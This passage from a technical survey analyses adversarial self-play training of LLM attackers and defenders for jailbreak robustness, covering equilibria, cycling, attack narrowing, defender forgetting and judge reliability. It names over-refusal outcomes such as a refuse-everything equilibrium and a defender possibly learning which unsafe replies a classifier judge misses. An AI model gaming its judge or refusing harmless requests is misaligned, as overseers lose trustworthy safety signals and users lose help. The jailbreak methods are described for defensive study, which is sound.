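where the maximum covers every possible attacker. The defender from update 16 of the two-attack run fails against images 95% of the time, and S* is 50%, so its exploitability is 45 percentage points. Now suppose a fresh attacker stops learning when it sends images 80% of the time. It succeeds in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%, or 77%, of its attacks. The developer learns that the exploitability is at least 27 points but not that it is really 45. Apart from sampling error, the test can underestimate exploitability but never overestimate it. A judge's mistakes can break this guarantee, because an attacker may learn to trigger false alarms instead of real failures.

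Nobody knows S* for language models, so researchers usually report the fresh attacker's success rate as a lower bound on the worst case. The duality gap does not require S*, but it does require a fresh defender trained against the frozen attacker. It is the fresh attacker's success rate minus the frozen attacker's success rate against the fresh defender. At update 16, the attacker sends forgeries 89% of the time, so the best defender holds it to 11%, and the gap is 95 − 11 = 84 points. Grnarova and colleagues also estimated the gap using only saved checkpoints as opponents. A cross-play matrix gives the same estimate, which misses any opponent outside the saved set. Even a full search may stop too early, at points that are not equilibria. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Madan (2020) make small random changes to the players to help the search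 escape such points.

An attacker's low success rate means little without a record of the effort behind it. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, in which no player has found a better response with the resources available. A useful report would give the attacker's starting model, its access to the defender, the number of queries and training updates, and the number of independent runs. It would also plot success against effort, since a curve still rising at the end suggests that the true success rate is higher.

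*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) includes such a plot for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which an equal share of the score is about 14%. The trained opponent scored at least 42%, but it played against an imitation of the real program because training against the original would have taken too much compute. According to the paper, the original is probably harder to exploit. Developers face the same problem when they test a copy of a language model that takes less compute to run.

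Repeating the test on several defender checkpoints, with equal effort each time, shows whether the worst case is improving. In the two-attack run, the success rates of perfect fresh attackers would fall and then rise again, revealing the cycle.

Developers can also add the fresh attacker to the cross-play matrix as a row. If it beats every saved defender, training probably never fixed the weakness. If it beats the newest defender but fails against an older one, the newest has likely forgotten how to resist the attack, though the attacker may instead have tailored its wording to the newest model. Training another attacker against the older defender, with the same effort, would help separate these explanations.

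## Training an attacker against a defender: rules, equilibria and shared weights

The toy defender cycles because it must choose a check before it sees the attacker's trick. A language model reads the whole prompt before it answers, which could remove the cycle. Whether it does depends on the rules of the game, what the judge rewards and how the two players learn.

### One training step in Self-RedTeam

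In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam system, one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each training step starts with a batch of seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Half of each kind go straight to the defender. The model, instructed to act as the attacker, rewrites the rest so that harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. It reasons before rewriting, but the defender sees only the finished prompt.

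The same model then receives the prompt with an instruction to act as the defender, reasons in private again and replies. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a further amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from the game is the negative of the defender's. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns one for rewrites that stay as harmful or harmless as the seed.

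The training algorithm subtracts a small KL penalty from the scores, then standardises them separately for each role, so that each role's average score is zero. It then updates the shared weights, and the updated model writes the next batch. Liu and colleagues found it critical to standardise the roles separately, because the two roles send opposite signals to the same weights.

To find out whether a learning attacker helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained both this defender and the self-play one on ordinary conversations too, to protect their quality as chatbots. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, the original model gave harmful replies 74% of the time, the defender trained on fixed attacks 51%, and the self-play defender 37%. On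 a collection of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) role-play attacks, both trained defenders gave harmful replies about 10% of the time. Across all their safety tests, the researchers reported an average gain from self-play of 17%.

During training, defenders that learned from fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless, but they did worse on attacks they hadn't seen. This supports training on new attacks, but not necessarily training against an attacker that learns. A closer comparison would use an attacker that keeps writing new prompts but doesn't improve, and work on later systems has made this comparison.

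### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, a defender at Nash equilibrium is safe on every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a refusal. Suppose an equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could send only that prompt and keep the defender's score at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender would score no more than −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

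The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose that at equilibrium the attacker holds the defender to an average score of 0 and never sends a certain prompt. The defender would answer that prompt usefully 90% of the time, scoring 0.5, and unsafely 10% of the time, scoring −1. Its average score on the prompt would be 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to start sending it, and the equilibrium holds even though the defender would sometimes reply unsafely. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee holds only on average, and uses a stricter equilibrium in which the defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some safe reply, such a defender never gives an unsafe one.

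A defender can also be safe at equilibrium without being useful. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that the equilibria range from a defender that refuses everything to an ideal one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as well as possible. The attacker minimises the defender's reward by sending only prompts for which no response scores higher than a refusal. Both defenders score 0 on those prompts and differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker no longer sends.

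Self-RedTeam's training rules make the worst of these outcomes less likely. Half of the seeds are harmless, half of those reach the defender unchanged, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. In some runs, the defender still refused too often. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, a version of Llama-3.1-8B answered only 53% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 94% for the full system.

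The penalty for refusing also complicates the theorem. Liu and colleagues extend it to a game in which defenders must not refuse harmless requests, and argue that the same proof applies. But the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. It needs a different fallback, such as a defender that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses only the harmful ones.

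### Why the game need not cycle

If a defender is safe and useful on every possible prompt, no attacker can make it fail, so it is a best response to every attacker. The attacker may keep changing its attacks, but the defender gains nothing by changing in response. This defender has the same role as the combined check in the toy game.

A formula that Paulus and colleagues use for their own system, AdvGame, makes the argument more precise. If the reward R depends only on the prompt x and the reply y, the defender's best policy is

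π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in the formula because it determines which prompts come up, but not which reply to a given prompt is best. The defender can therefore settle first, and the attacker can then settle on a best response to it. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has a single Nash equilibrium.

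In rock–paper–scissors, every choice loses to another, so the rules themselves can produce a cycle. The attacker–defender game lacks this structure if the defender can treat each prompt separately and knows what each one calls for. In that case, a lasting cycle must have some other cause.

### What could bring the cycle back

One possible cause is limited capacity. The formula treats the defender as a lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to handle every kind of attack well at once. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analyses a simple case in which the defender is a linear classifier, with one weight per input feature. Some features are "non-robust", meaning that the adversary can reverse what they indicate. When such features are present,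 alternating best responses may never converge, even though the game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier. This result shows that limited capacity can prevent convergence, but large language models are far more flexible than linear classifiers, so it may not be the cause here.

A defender with limited capacity could still avoid the cycle by refusing anything doubtful, but it would then be penalized for refusing harmless requests. If that penalty is too large, the cycle can return, as it can with the combined check in the toy game.

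Hidden intent can cause a cycle even with unlimited capacity. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and the attacker can word any request either as fiction or as a professional's question, so the text doesn't reveal whether the request is harmful. If the defender answers fiction and refuses professionals, the attacker words the harmful requests as fiction and the harmless ones as professional questions, and the defender gets every one wrong. The defender's best response is to swap its rules, and it is then right every time until the attacker swaps too, as in the two-attack game. At equilibrium, the defender treats both wordings alike and gets half of the requests wrong.

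This kind of cycle depends on which text the judge receives. In Self-RedTeam, WildGuard labels the rewritten prompt, so the judge and the defender receive the same text and each prompt has a correct reply. In MAGIC, the reward for refusing depends on the original seed, which the defender never receives. AdvGame's judge also uses the seed. Identical prompts from different seeds can therefore require opposite replies, and the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for harmful seeds. Paulus and colleagues derive an ideal defender that has access to the seed and its category, but they acknowledge that the real defender must infer both from the prompt.

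Incomplete learning is probably the hardest cause of cycling to rule out. The defender learns only from the prompts that the attacker currently sends. If the attacker has stopped forging messages, a defender that can no longer reject forgeries earns as much as one that still can, so the reward does not favor keeping the skill. If the defender loses it, the attacker may return to forgeries, creating a cycle that the payoffs alone would not cause. ARLAS, a training system for web agents, guards against this by using a population of attackers.

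The argument against cycling also depends on the judge, since "safe on every prompt" means rated safe by the judge. If the judge changes during training, the defender's best response may shift, and if the judge misses some unsafe replies, that best response may leave real users at risk. Long conversations raise a problem similar to hidden intent, because the defender has to answer early messages before it is clear how someone will combine the replies.

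### Evidence from attackers and defenders in training

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reports evidence of strong non-transitivity in a game of this kind. The spread of the payoffs grew and then shrank during training, which the paper compares to the shape of a spinning top. But this doesn't establish a cycle, because the payoffs would also spread out and close up again if the players had a clear order of strength and some improved before others. Czarnecki and colleagues instead measured the size of clusters of strategies, in games where both sides have the same options.

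*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of steady progress. The researchers trained an attacker to build whole tasks for a software agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The attacker and the defender were separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The researchers then made a cross-play matrix from several stages of training, using 100 held-out seeds.

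Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender in the matrix, and later defenders resisted every attacker better. Against the original defender, the attack success rate rose from 56% for the first attacker to 93% for the last. Against the final defender, the last attacker's success rate was 50%. This matches the steady-progress pattern, with no sign of cycling or forgetting among the saved models. But the final defender still failed half the time against the last attacker, so training may have stopped while easy improvements remained, and a cycle could still begin if it continued.

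### One set of weights for two opposed roles

Self-RedTeam's use of a single model introduces a different problem. To see how the two roles affect each other, let a be an attack, d the defender's reply and r the defender's reward. The model π writes the attack with probability π(a) and the reply with probability π(d|a), so the defender's average reward is

J = Σ π(a) · π(d|a) · r(a,d)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this rule to both factors gives

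∇J = E[ r · (∇log π(a) + ∇log π(d|a)) ]

where E means the average over attacks and replies. The attacker wants J to fall, so its gradient is −∇J. If both roles followed their full gradients at once, the two updates would cancel and the model would learn nothing.

Actual training avoids this because each role's reward adjusts only the words written in that role. The defender's update is g_D = E[r · ∇log π(d|a)], and the attacker's is g_A = −E[r · ∇log π(a)]. Together they give the expression that La Malfa and colleagues analyse:

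g_D + g_A = E[ r · (∇log π(d|a) − ∇log π(a)) ]

When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update raises the probability of the safe reply and lowers that of the attack. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update raises the probability of the attack and lowers that of the unsafe reply. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict in the shared weights, so the model settles into a compromise in which it avoids attacks it can already resist but doesn't discover much stronger ones.

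Two separate models would make the same pair of changes, however. Sharing adds a side effect, which a small defender update of size η makes visible. The attacker's average reward is −J, and its full gradient is g_A − g_D. The defender's update therefore changes the attacker's reward by approximately

η · (g_A · g_D − |g_D|²)

The first term measures how closely the two updates point in the same direction, and it arises only because the roles share weights. Learning to defend makes the model better at attacking if this term is positive and worse if it is negative. The second term is the ordinary loss from facing a better defender.

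The algebra doesn't determine which of these happens. Knowing how attacks work might help the model in both roles, and the separate instructions may let it keep the roles partly apart. Harmful interference might weaken the attacker rather than produce a cycle, and the defender would then look safe because it had never faced a strong attack.

### Separating the roles with adapters

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains two "adapters" (small sets of added weights), one for attacking and one for defending. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the shared-weight term disappears. The players still affect each other through the prompts and replies they produce. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the larger adapters they tested add about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the total.

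They then played each method's attacker against the other method's defender on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The separate-adapter attackers beat Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models and 18% with 7-billion-parameter models. Self-RedTeam's attackers beat the separate-adapter defenders 6% of the time at both sizes.

Those results reflect the strength of both the attackers and the defenders. A further test partly separated the two by having both methods' attackers target the same untrained model. The adapter attackers succeeded 35% of the time at the smaller size and 24% at the larger, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Much of the difference in cross-play could therefore come from better attackers.

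Fixed safety tests show a less consistent advantage for the adapter defenders. At 3 billion parameters, WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded 72% of the time against the adapter defender and 89% against Self-RedTeam's. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, at 66% to the adapter defender's 71%. If interference between the roles were the main obstacle, separating them should help at every size. The comparison also changes how many weights are trainable, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Some adapter training runs also collapsed into nonsense, such as long strings of exclamation marks.

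### Changing the payoffs and the judge

AdvGame also separates the players, but it uses two full models and changes the rewards. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. An attack that changes the meaning of the seed automatically loses to one that preserves it. These rewards make the game general-sum, and the attacker no longer benefits from making the defender produce gibberish.

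The judge compares two outputs instead of scoring each one. It compares two replies to the same prompt when training the defender, and two attacks along with the replies they produced when training the attacker. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models judge them more reliably than they assign numerical scores. The researchers also generate the training examples with running averages of the two models' weights, which change more slowly than the latest weights.

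They tested these choices by removing them one at a time. The table gives attack success rates for defenders built from Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench is another public test of resistance to harmful requests. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that uses numerical scores.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
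| AdvGame with comparisons | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Same, with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Same, with each reply scored alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Same, without averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame's GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its use of separate models and general-sum rewards. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on HarmBench. Most of the remaining improvement came with the comparisons and the training method built around them. Separate weights therefore seem to explain only part of AdvGame's advantage.

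The fixed attacker had learned the required output format but not how to win. It still wrote prompts throughout training, so this comparison isolates the value of a learning attacker better than Liu and colleagues' does. Training the attacker roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit for software agents. Before they added any other improvements, attacks on one safety test succeeded 31% of the time after training with a fixed attacker and 23% after training with a learning one.

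Removing the averaged models hurt performance the most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the players overfit to each other's recent changes. That would be consistent with cycling, because an averaged model responds less sharply to the opponent's latest change. But averaging can also smooth out ordinary training noise, which would occur with a fixed attacker too. Removing the averages while keeping the attacker fixed would help distinguish these explanations. If performance still collapsed, a cycle between two learners could not be the whole cause.

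AdvGame's gains also depend on the type of attack. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly refines its prompts against the defender, succeeded 7% of the time against AdvGame and 37% against Self-RedTeam. An attack that searches for unreadable strings of characters succeeded about equally often against both, at 25% for AdvGame and 23% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame trains only against readable text, and Paulus and colleagues say they did not aim to stop unreadable attacks.

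### Starting with a capable attacker

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in their game, with erratic rewards and a defender that got worse over time. They acknowledged that better settings or rewards might fix this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* presents a version called AdvGRPO that trained successfully, and attributes much of the difficulty to a mismatch between the untrained players.

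GRPO generates several outputs for the same task and compares each one's score with the group's average. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. When both players start untrained, nearly every attack fails, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. The scores therefore contain little information about how either player could improve.

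AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone against a frozen GPT-4.1 before pairing it with a defender. It also standardises each type of reward separately before adding them up. The attacker, for example, earns one reward for causing harmful replies and another for prompts that are coherent and stay on the task. Without standardisation, a reward whose scores vary widely can outweigh one whose scores vary little. AdvGRPO also trains only one player at a time, keeping the other frozen and swapping them every ten steps.

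In joint training, the attacker won easily at first, then the defender caught up. Their rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. Training with a stronger attacker produced a safer defender, which failed on 21% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests when the attacker had 14 billion parameters and 32% when it had 7 billion. But the attacks became less varied, which may have left the defender weaker against unfamiliar ones.

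The researchers then removed each component in turn and trained every version three times. With all components, the average failure rate on WildJailbreak was 22%. It was 32% without the attacker's early training, 30% without separate standardising, and 23% when the players switched after every step. The first two changes also made the results vary much more between runs, with standard deviations of 17 and 15 points. Given this variation and only three runs per version, the averages are uncertain.

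All the versions trained stably, including the one whose attacker started untrained. The experiment therefore supports using these components to make the defender safer, but it doesn't identify what caused the instability in AdvGame. The researchers judged stability by whether the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, which it could do while cycling through its defences. The fluctuating rewards don't show whether it cycled, since they could reflect steady adaptation by both players or a cycle that died out. A cross-play matrix covering those 500 steps could distinguish the two.

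## Attackers that narrow and defenders that forget

AdvGRPO's attacks became less varied during joint training. Other experiments have examined why attackers lose variety and whether defenders forget how to handle the attacks that disappear.

### Narrowing with and without a learning defender

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether a learning defender causes the narrowing. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker, a copy of Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender, the smaller Phi-4-mini, answered them, and a classifier labeled which attacks succeeded. Tava ran three versions, once each. In the first, the defender learned after every second iteration, and in the second, it stayed frozen. In the third, the defender learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved.

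To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its content, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. The share of diversity kept is that average divided by the untrained attacker's, so 1 means no change. The last column of the table gives the success rate against the untrained defender.

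| Version | Diversity kept, iteration 12 | Diversity kept, iteration 24 | Success rate, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Learning defender, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacks narrowed in all three versions. A learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The variety of attacks against that defender rose at first, reaching 1.14 at iteration 7, but by iteration 24 the attacks were almost as narrow as those in the frozen version.

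The size of the delay is uncertain because each version was run only once. The first two versions had identical settings until the first defender update, yet by then they already differed by 0.16. Three earlier runs with a learning defender kept 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 of their diversity at iteration 12, so 0.891 is unusually high, although all four runs were well above 0.496. Attacks also grew longer during training, which explains part of the decline. Adjusted for length, the final figures were 0.57 with the frozen defender, 0.68 with the learning defender and 0.84 with the slower attacker.

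### How the reward favours past winners

Tava's attacker earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO then compared the 16 attacks on each request:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + η)

Here r_i is the reward for attack i, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the words of an attack more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. When 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, A_i is about +1.7 for each successful attack and −0.6 for each failed one. If only one attack succeeds, its A_i is nearly +4.

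This formula does not reward an attack for being different from earlier ones. A new attack that fails counts against the attacker as much as a failed copy of an old one.

In all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs, the winners were also more alike than the attacks as a whole. Over iterations 2 to 12 of the new runs, an attack whose closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same request. Rewarding winners would therefore shift the attacker towards an already narrow group, and the next batch would come mostly from that group. By the last four iterations, at least 80% of the attacks in both full-speed versions began with the same four words.

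The explanation fits the data, but Tava didn't measure whether each update made the winning attacks more probable. Adding a reward for variety would have tested the explanation more directly, but no version did this. The narrowing does not seem to come only from lone winners. Their share of the positive training signal fell from about half early in the three earlier runs to less than 8% at the end, but the attacks kept narrowing.

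### Why this isn't cycling

Against a frozen defender, each attack has a fixed chance of success, so an attacker can improve by concentrating on its best attacks, and the ones it abandons never become worth reviving. In the two-attack game, if the defender's rate of checking for forgeries stayed at 80%, the attacker would learn to send only images, and there would be no cycle.

Even Tava's learning defender put little pressure on the attacker to switch to new kinds of attack. Attacks that resembled recent winners had a 14-point advantage just after a defender update and a 13-point advantage otherwise. If the defender had learned to block recent winners, that advantage should have shrunk after each update. Each update had only about 12 optimisation steps, which may have been too few to make the attacker change, so the results may not apply to a defender that learns as fast as its opponent.

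In the frozen version, the most common type of attack alternated between hypothetical scenarios and a type labelled "transformation", even though the defender never changed. An old type of attack can therefore return for reasons unrelated to the defender, and an observer could easily mistake this ordinary drift for a cycle.

### MAGIC's weakening attacker

MAGIC, developed by Wen and colleagues, trains separate attacker and defender models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. Before the game, the attacker is trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, each with written-out reasoning. Without this preparation, it refuses to write many of the attacks. During the game, it rewrites equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and both models receive rewards similar to those in Self-RedTeam.

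On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded 20% of the time against MAGIC's defender, compared with 44% against Self-RedTeam's and 70% against the original model. A defender trained against a frozen attacker did even better, at 13%, so in this experiment the attacker's continued learning didn't make the defender safer on WildJailbreak. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while MAGIC's answered 95%, so the continued learning did help the defender stay useful.

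Wen and colleagues also made a cross-play matrix from saved attackers and defenders, using 320 requests from HarmBench. They report that the attacker improved early in training, but better attacks became harder to find as the defender adapted. They interpret this levelling-off as a move towards equilibrium.

Another explanation is that the attacker had become weaker, since its success rate against four outside models also fell. In that test, Yu and colleagues also ran the attacker from their own system, DACE, which builds on MAGIC by rewarding the attacker for variety and retraining the defender on old attacks. They used 600 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

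| Target model | MAGIC, step 150 | MAGIC, step 300 | DACE, step 150 | DACE, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 29.50% | 6.67% | 59.83% | 65.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.50% | 25.83% | 81.17% | 86.67% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 33.17% | 13.33% | 43.33% | 45.67% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.33% | 11.50% | 69.50% | 73.50% |
| Average | 43.88% | 14.33% | 63.46% | 67.71% |

Against all four models, MAGIC's attacker got worse while DACE's improved. Yu and colleagues also tested attackers trained without the preparatory examples, which averaged 47.33% for MAGIC and 52.67% for DACE. They describe these scores as the start of each trend, but the scores come from different training runs than the rest of the trend.

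Narrowing could explain part of MAGIC's decline. An attacker that specialises in one defender's weaknesses should do worse against other models. However, the success rate of MAGIC's attacker against its own defender also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%, so it wasn't simply getting better against its partner at the expense of general skill. It may have had too little useful feedback, since GRPO provides no learning signal from a group in which every attack fails equally. This test includes only one run of each system, so the decline might not recur.

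### Rewarding the attacker for variety

Yu and colleagues call the attacker's problem strategy collapse. To measure it, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role play, slang and misspelling, which gives 120 cells. If p_b is the share of attacks in cell b, the attacker has collapsed when

H(p) / log 120 < τ, where H(p) = −Σ p_b log p_b

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread. The ratio is 1 if every cell has an equal share and 0 if one cell has all the attacks. The threshold τ can be any number between 0 and 1.

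DACE adds a coverage reward for attacks in neglected cells. For an attack x and an archive A of earlier successful attacks, it is

R(x) = max(0, [H(A + x) − H(A)] / max_b [H(A + x_b) − H(A)])

The numerator is the increase in the archive's entropy from adding x, and the denominator is the largest increase that an attack in any cell could produce. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Without this division, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew, because one more attack would barely change the mix of attacks.

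Suppose there were only three cells, containing 6, 3 and 1 attacks. A new attack that succeeded would earn 1 in the third cell, 0.19 in the second and nothing in the first. A failed attack would earn half as much, so the attacker has some reason to explore cells where it hasn't yet succeeded.

The coverage reward does broaden the archive. At the end of training, DACE's archive had an entropy ratio of 0.90 and covered every cell. Without the reward, the ratio was 0.52 and the archive covered only 35% of the cells. The difference from MAGIC is less clear. Over the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but DACE used many of its cells rarely, so the two entropy ratios were nearly the same, at 0.72 and 0.71. By the measure in the formal definition, MAGIC's attacker had hardly collapsed more than DACE's.

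Self-labelling is a possible loophole because the attacker could falsely claim a rare cell. Yu and colleagues checked 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training with an independent classifier, which agreed with 94% to 96% of the labels.

The grid also can't detect when attacks within a cell become more similar. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of attack types became more even during training, but the average distance between attacks of the same type fell from 0.21 to 0.13. A grid would have shown diversity increasing in that run.

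DACE's attacker transferred to much stronger models. When Yu and colleagues used it inside AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack method that builds a library of strategies, it succeeded on 15% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% against GPT-5.5, compared with 7% and 10% for an untrained attacker. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 12% and 13%, so it was still useful as part of a wider search.

### Choosing which old attacks to replay

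To prevent forgetting, DACE trains the defender on old attacks along with new ones. Each defender update uses 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive. For each archived attack, the system counts the successes s and failures f it has recorded, and estimates the chance that the attack still works as

p̂ = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A newly archived attack has one success (s = 1) and no failures (f = 0), so its estimate is 2/3. On each replay, the defender writes four replies. If any is unsafe, s rises by 1. Otherwise, f rises by 1. At the start of each round, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are a poor guide to a defender that has since changed.

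The estimate is the average of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the attack's successes and failures. To choose attacks for replay, the system draws one random number from each attack's distribution and takes the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This favours dangerous attacks but also gives uncertain ones a chance. For example, an attack with 9 successes and 4 failures and a new attack both have an estimate of 2/3, but the new attack's draw has a 19% chance of being above 0.9, compared with about 1% for the well-tested one.

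The system deletes an attack once its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts total more than 2. A new attack that fails twice within one round has an estimate of 0.4 and a total count of 3, so the system deletes it.

### Did the defenders forget?

Yu and colleagues define forgetting between steps t₀ and t by

F(t₀, t) = E[ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)]

ASR_t(x) is the success rate of attack x against the defender at step t. The average is over the attacker's successful attacks at step t₀. The defender has forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

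This definition misses skills that the defender gains and then loses. Suppose forged messages beat the defender at step 100, fail at step 200 and work again at step 300. F is about zero because it compares step 300 with step 100, when the same attacks were already succeeding. To detect the loss, F would have to compare step 300 with the step at which the defender resisted the attack best.

Their experiment used a simpler measure. They took 4,000 attacks archived around an earlier step and replayed them against the final defender from the same run. They did this for the full system and for a version without replay during training:

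| Attacks archived around | Full DACE | DACE without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| Step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Step 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best against the final defender. Forgetting would produce this pattern, which is the most direct evidence of forgetting in these systems. But the archive contains only attacks that succeeded when the attacker made them, so the final defender may never have learned to resist some of them. Replaying the step-100 attacks against the defender from step 200 would help separate the two explanations. If they mostly failed against that defender but succeeded against the final one, the defender must have forgotten how to resist them.

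The comparison also isn't quite even. Each version faced attacks from its own archive, and the attacks may differ in strength between archives. The full system's defender had practised on archived attacks, possibly including some used in the test. Each version also ran only once.

The evidence for forgetting in MAGIC is weaker still, because nobody has measured it directly. Yu and colleagues say that training of this kind causes forgetting, but they tested DACE without replay, which kept the grid and the coverage reward. They published no cross-play matrix for MAGIC, and Wen and colleagues don't mention old attacks working again when they describe their own matrix.

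DACE does have a matrix, and it shows the pattern expected from steady progress, with later attackers doing better against each defender and later defenders doing better against each attacker. When a defender meets an attacker from an earlier round, the success rate never exceeds 1.88%. But the test used 320 requests, so 1.88% is only 6 successes, and the 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4% includes every value on the diagonal. The matrix therefore rules out a large return of old attacks, but it is too imprecise to detect a small cycle.

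An attacker's low success rate against the defender it trained with can also be misleading, because the defender may resist that attacker better than others. In the transfer test, DACE's final attacker succeeded 5.3% of the time against its own defender, while a model with no training as an attacker succeeded 10.3% of the time. Against MAGIC's defender, the corresponding rates were 3.8% and 10.5%.

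The results also depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the training reward, flagged replies to 25% of the 320 HarmBench requests as unsafe before training and 0.9% after DACE. GPT-4o flagged 26% before and 12% after. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's finer scale, but a defender that had learned which unsafe replies Qwen3Guard misses would produce a similar gap. Under a second set of scoring instructions, GPT-4o's figures were 41% and 6%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

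The comparison between systems also depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard, the original judge, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 6.8% against DACE and 19.8% against MAGIC. With GPT-4o, the rates were almost equal, at 25.7% and 26.2%. DACE kept a clearer lead on some other tests, including HarmBench. Removing replay raised DACE's WildJailbreak rate from 6.8% to 16.0%, but only Qwen3Guard scored that comparison, so the evidence that replay makes the defender safer overall depends on that judge.

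MAGIC and DACE were both trained on single prompts, so Yu and colleagues used X-Teaming to test whether their defences also work against attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming plans ten such attacks for each harmful request and counts a success if any of them works. On Qwen2.5-7B, its success rate fell from 94.9% for the original model to 85.4% for MAGIC and 79.1% for DACE. The share of individual attacks that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5% with DACE. This is an improvement, but an attacker with ten attempts would still succeed on almost four in five requests.

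### A simpler replay rule

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier replay method, Safety Self-Play. One model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge scores each reply from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus that. Prompts that beat the defender go into one pool, and requests the attacker failed to turn into a working attack go into another.

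The replay priority of item i is

(1 − r_i) + c · √(ln N / (n_i + 1))

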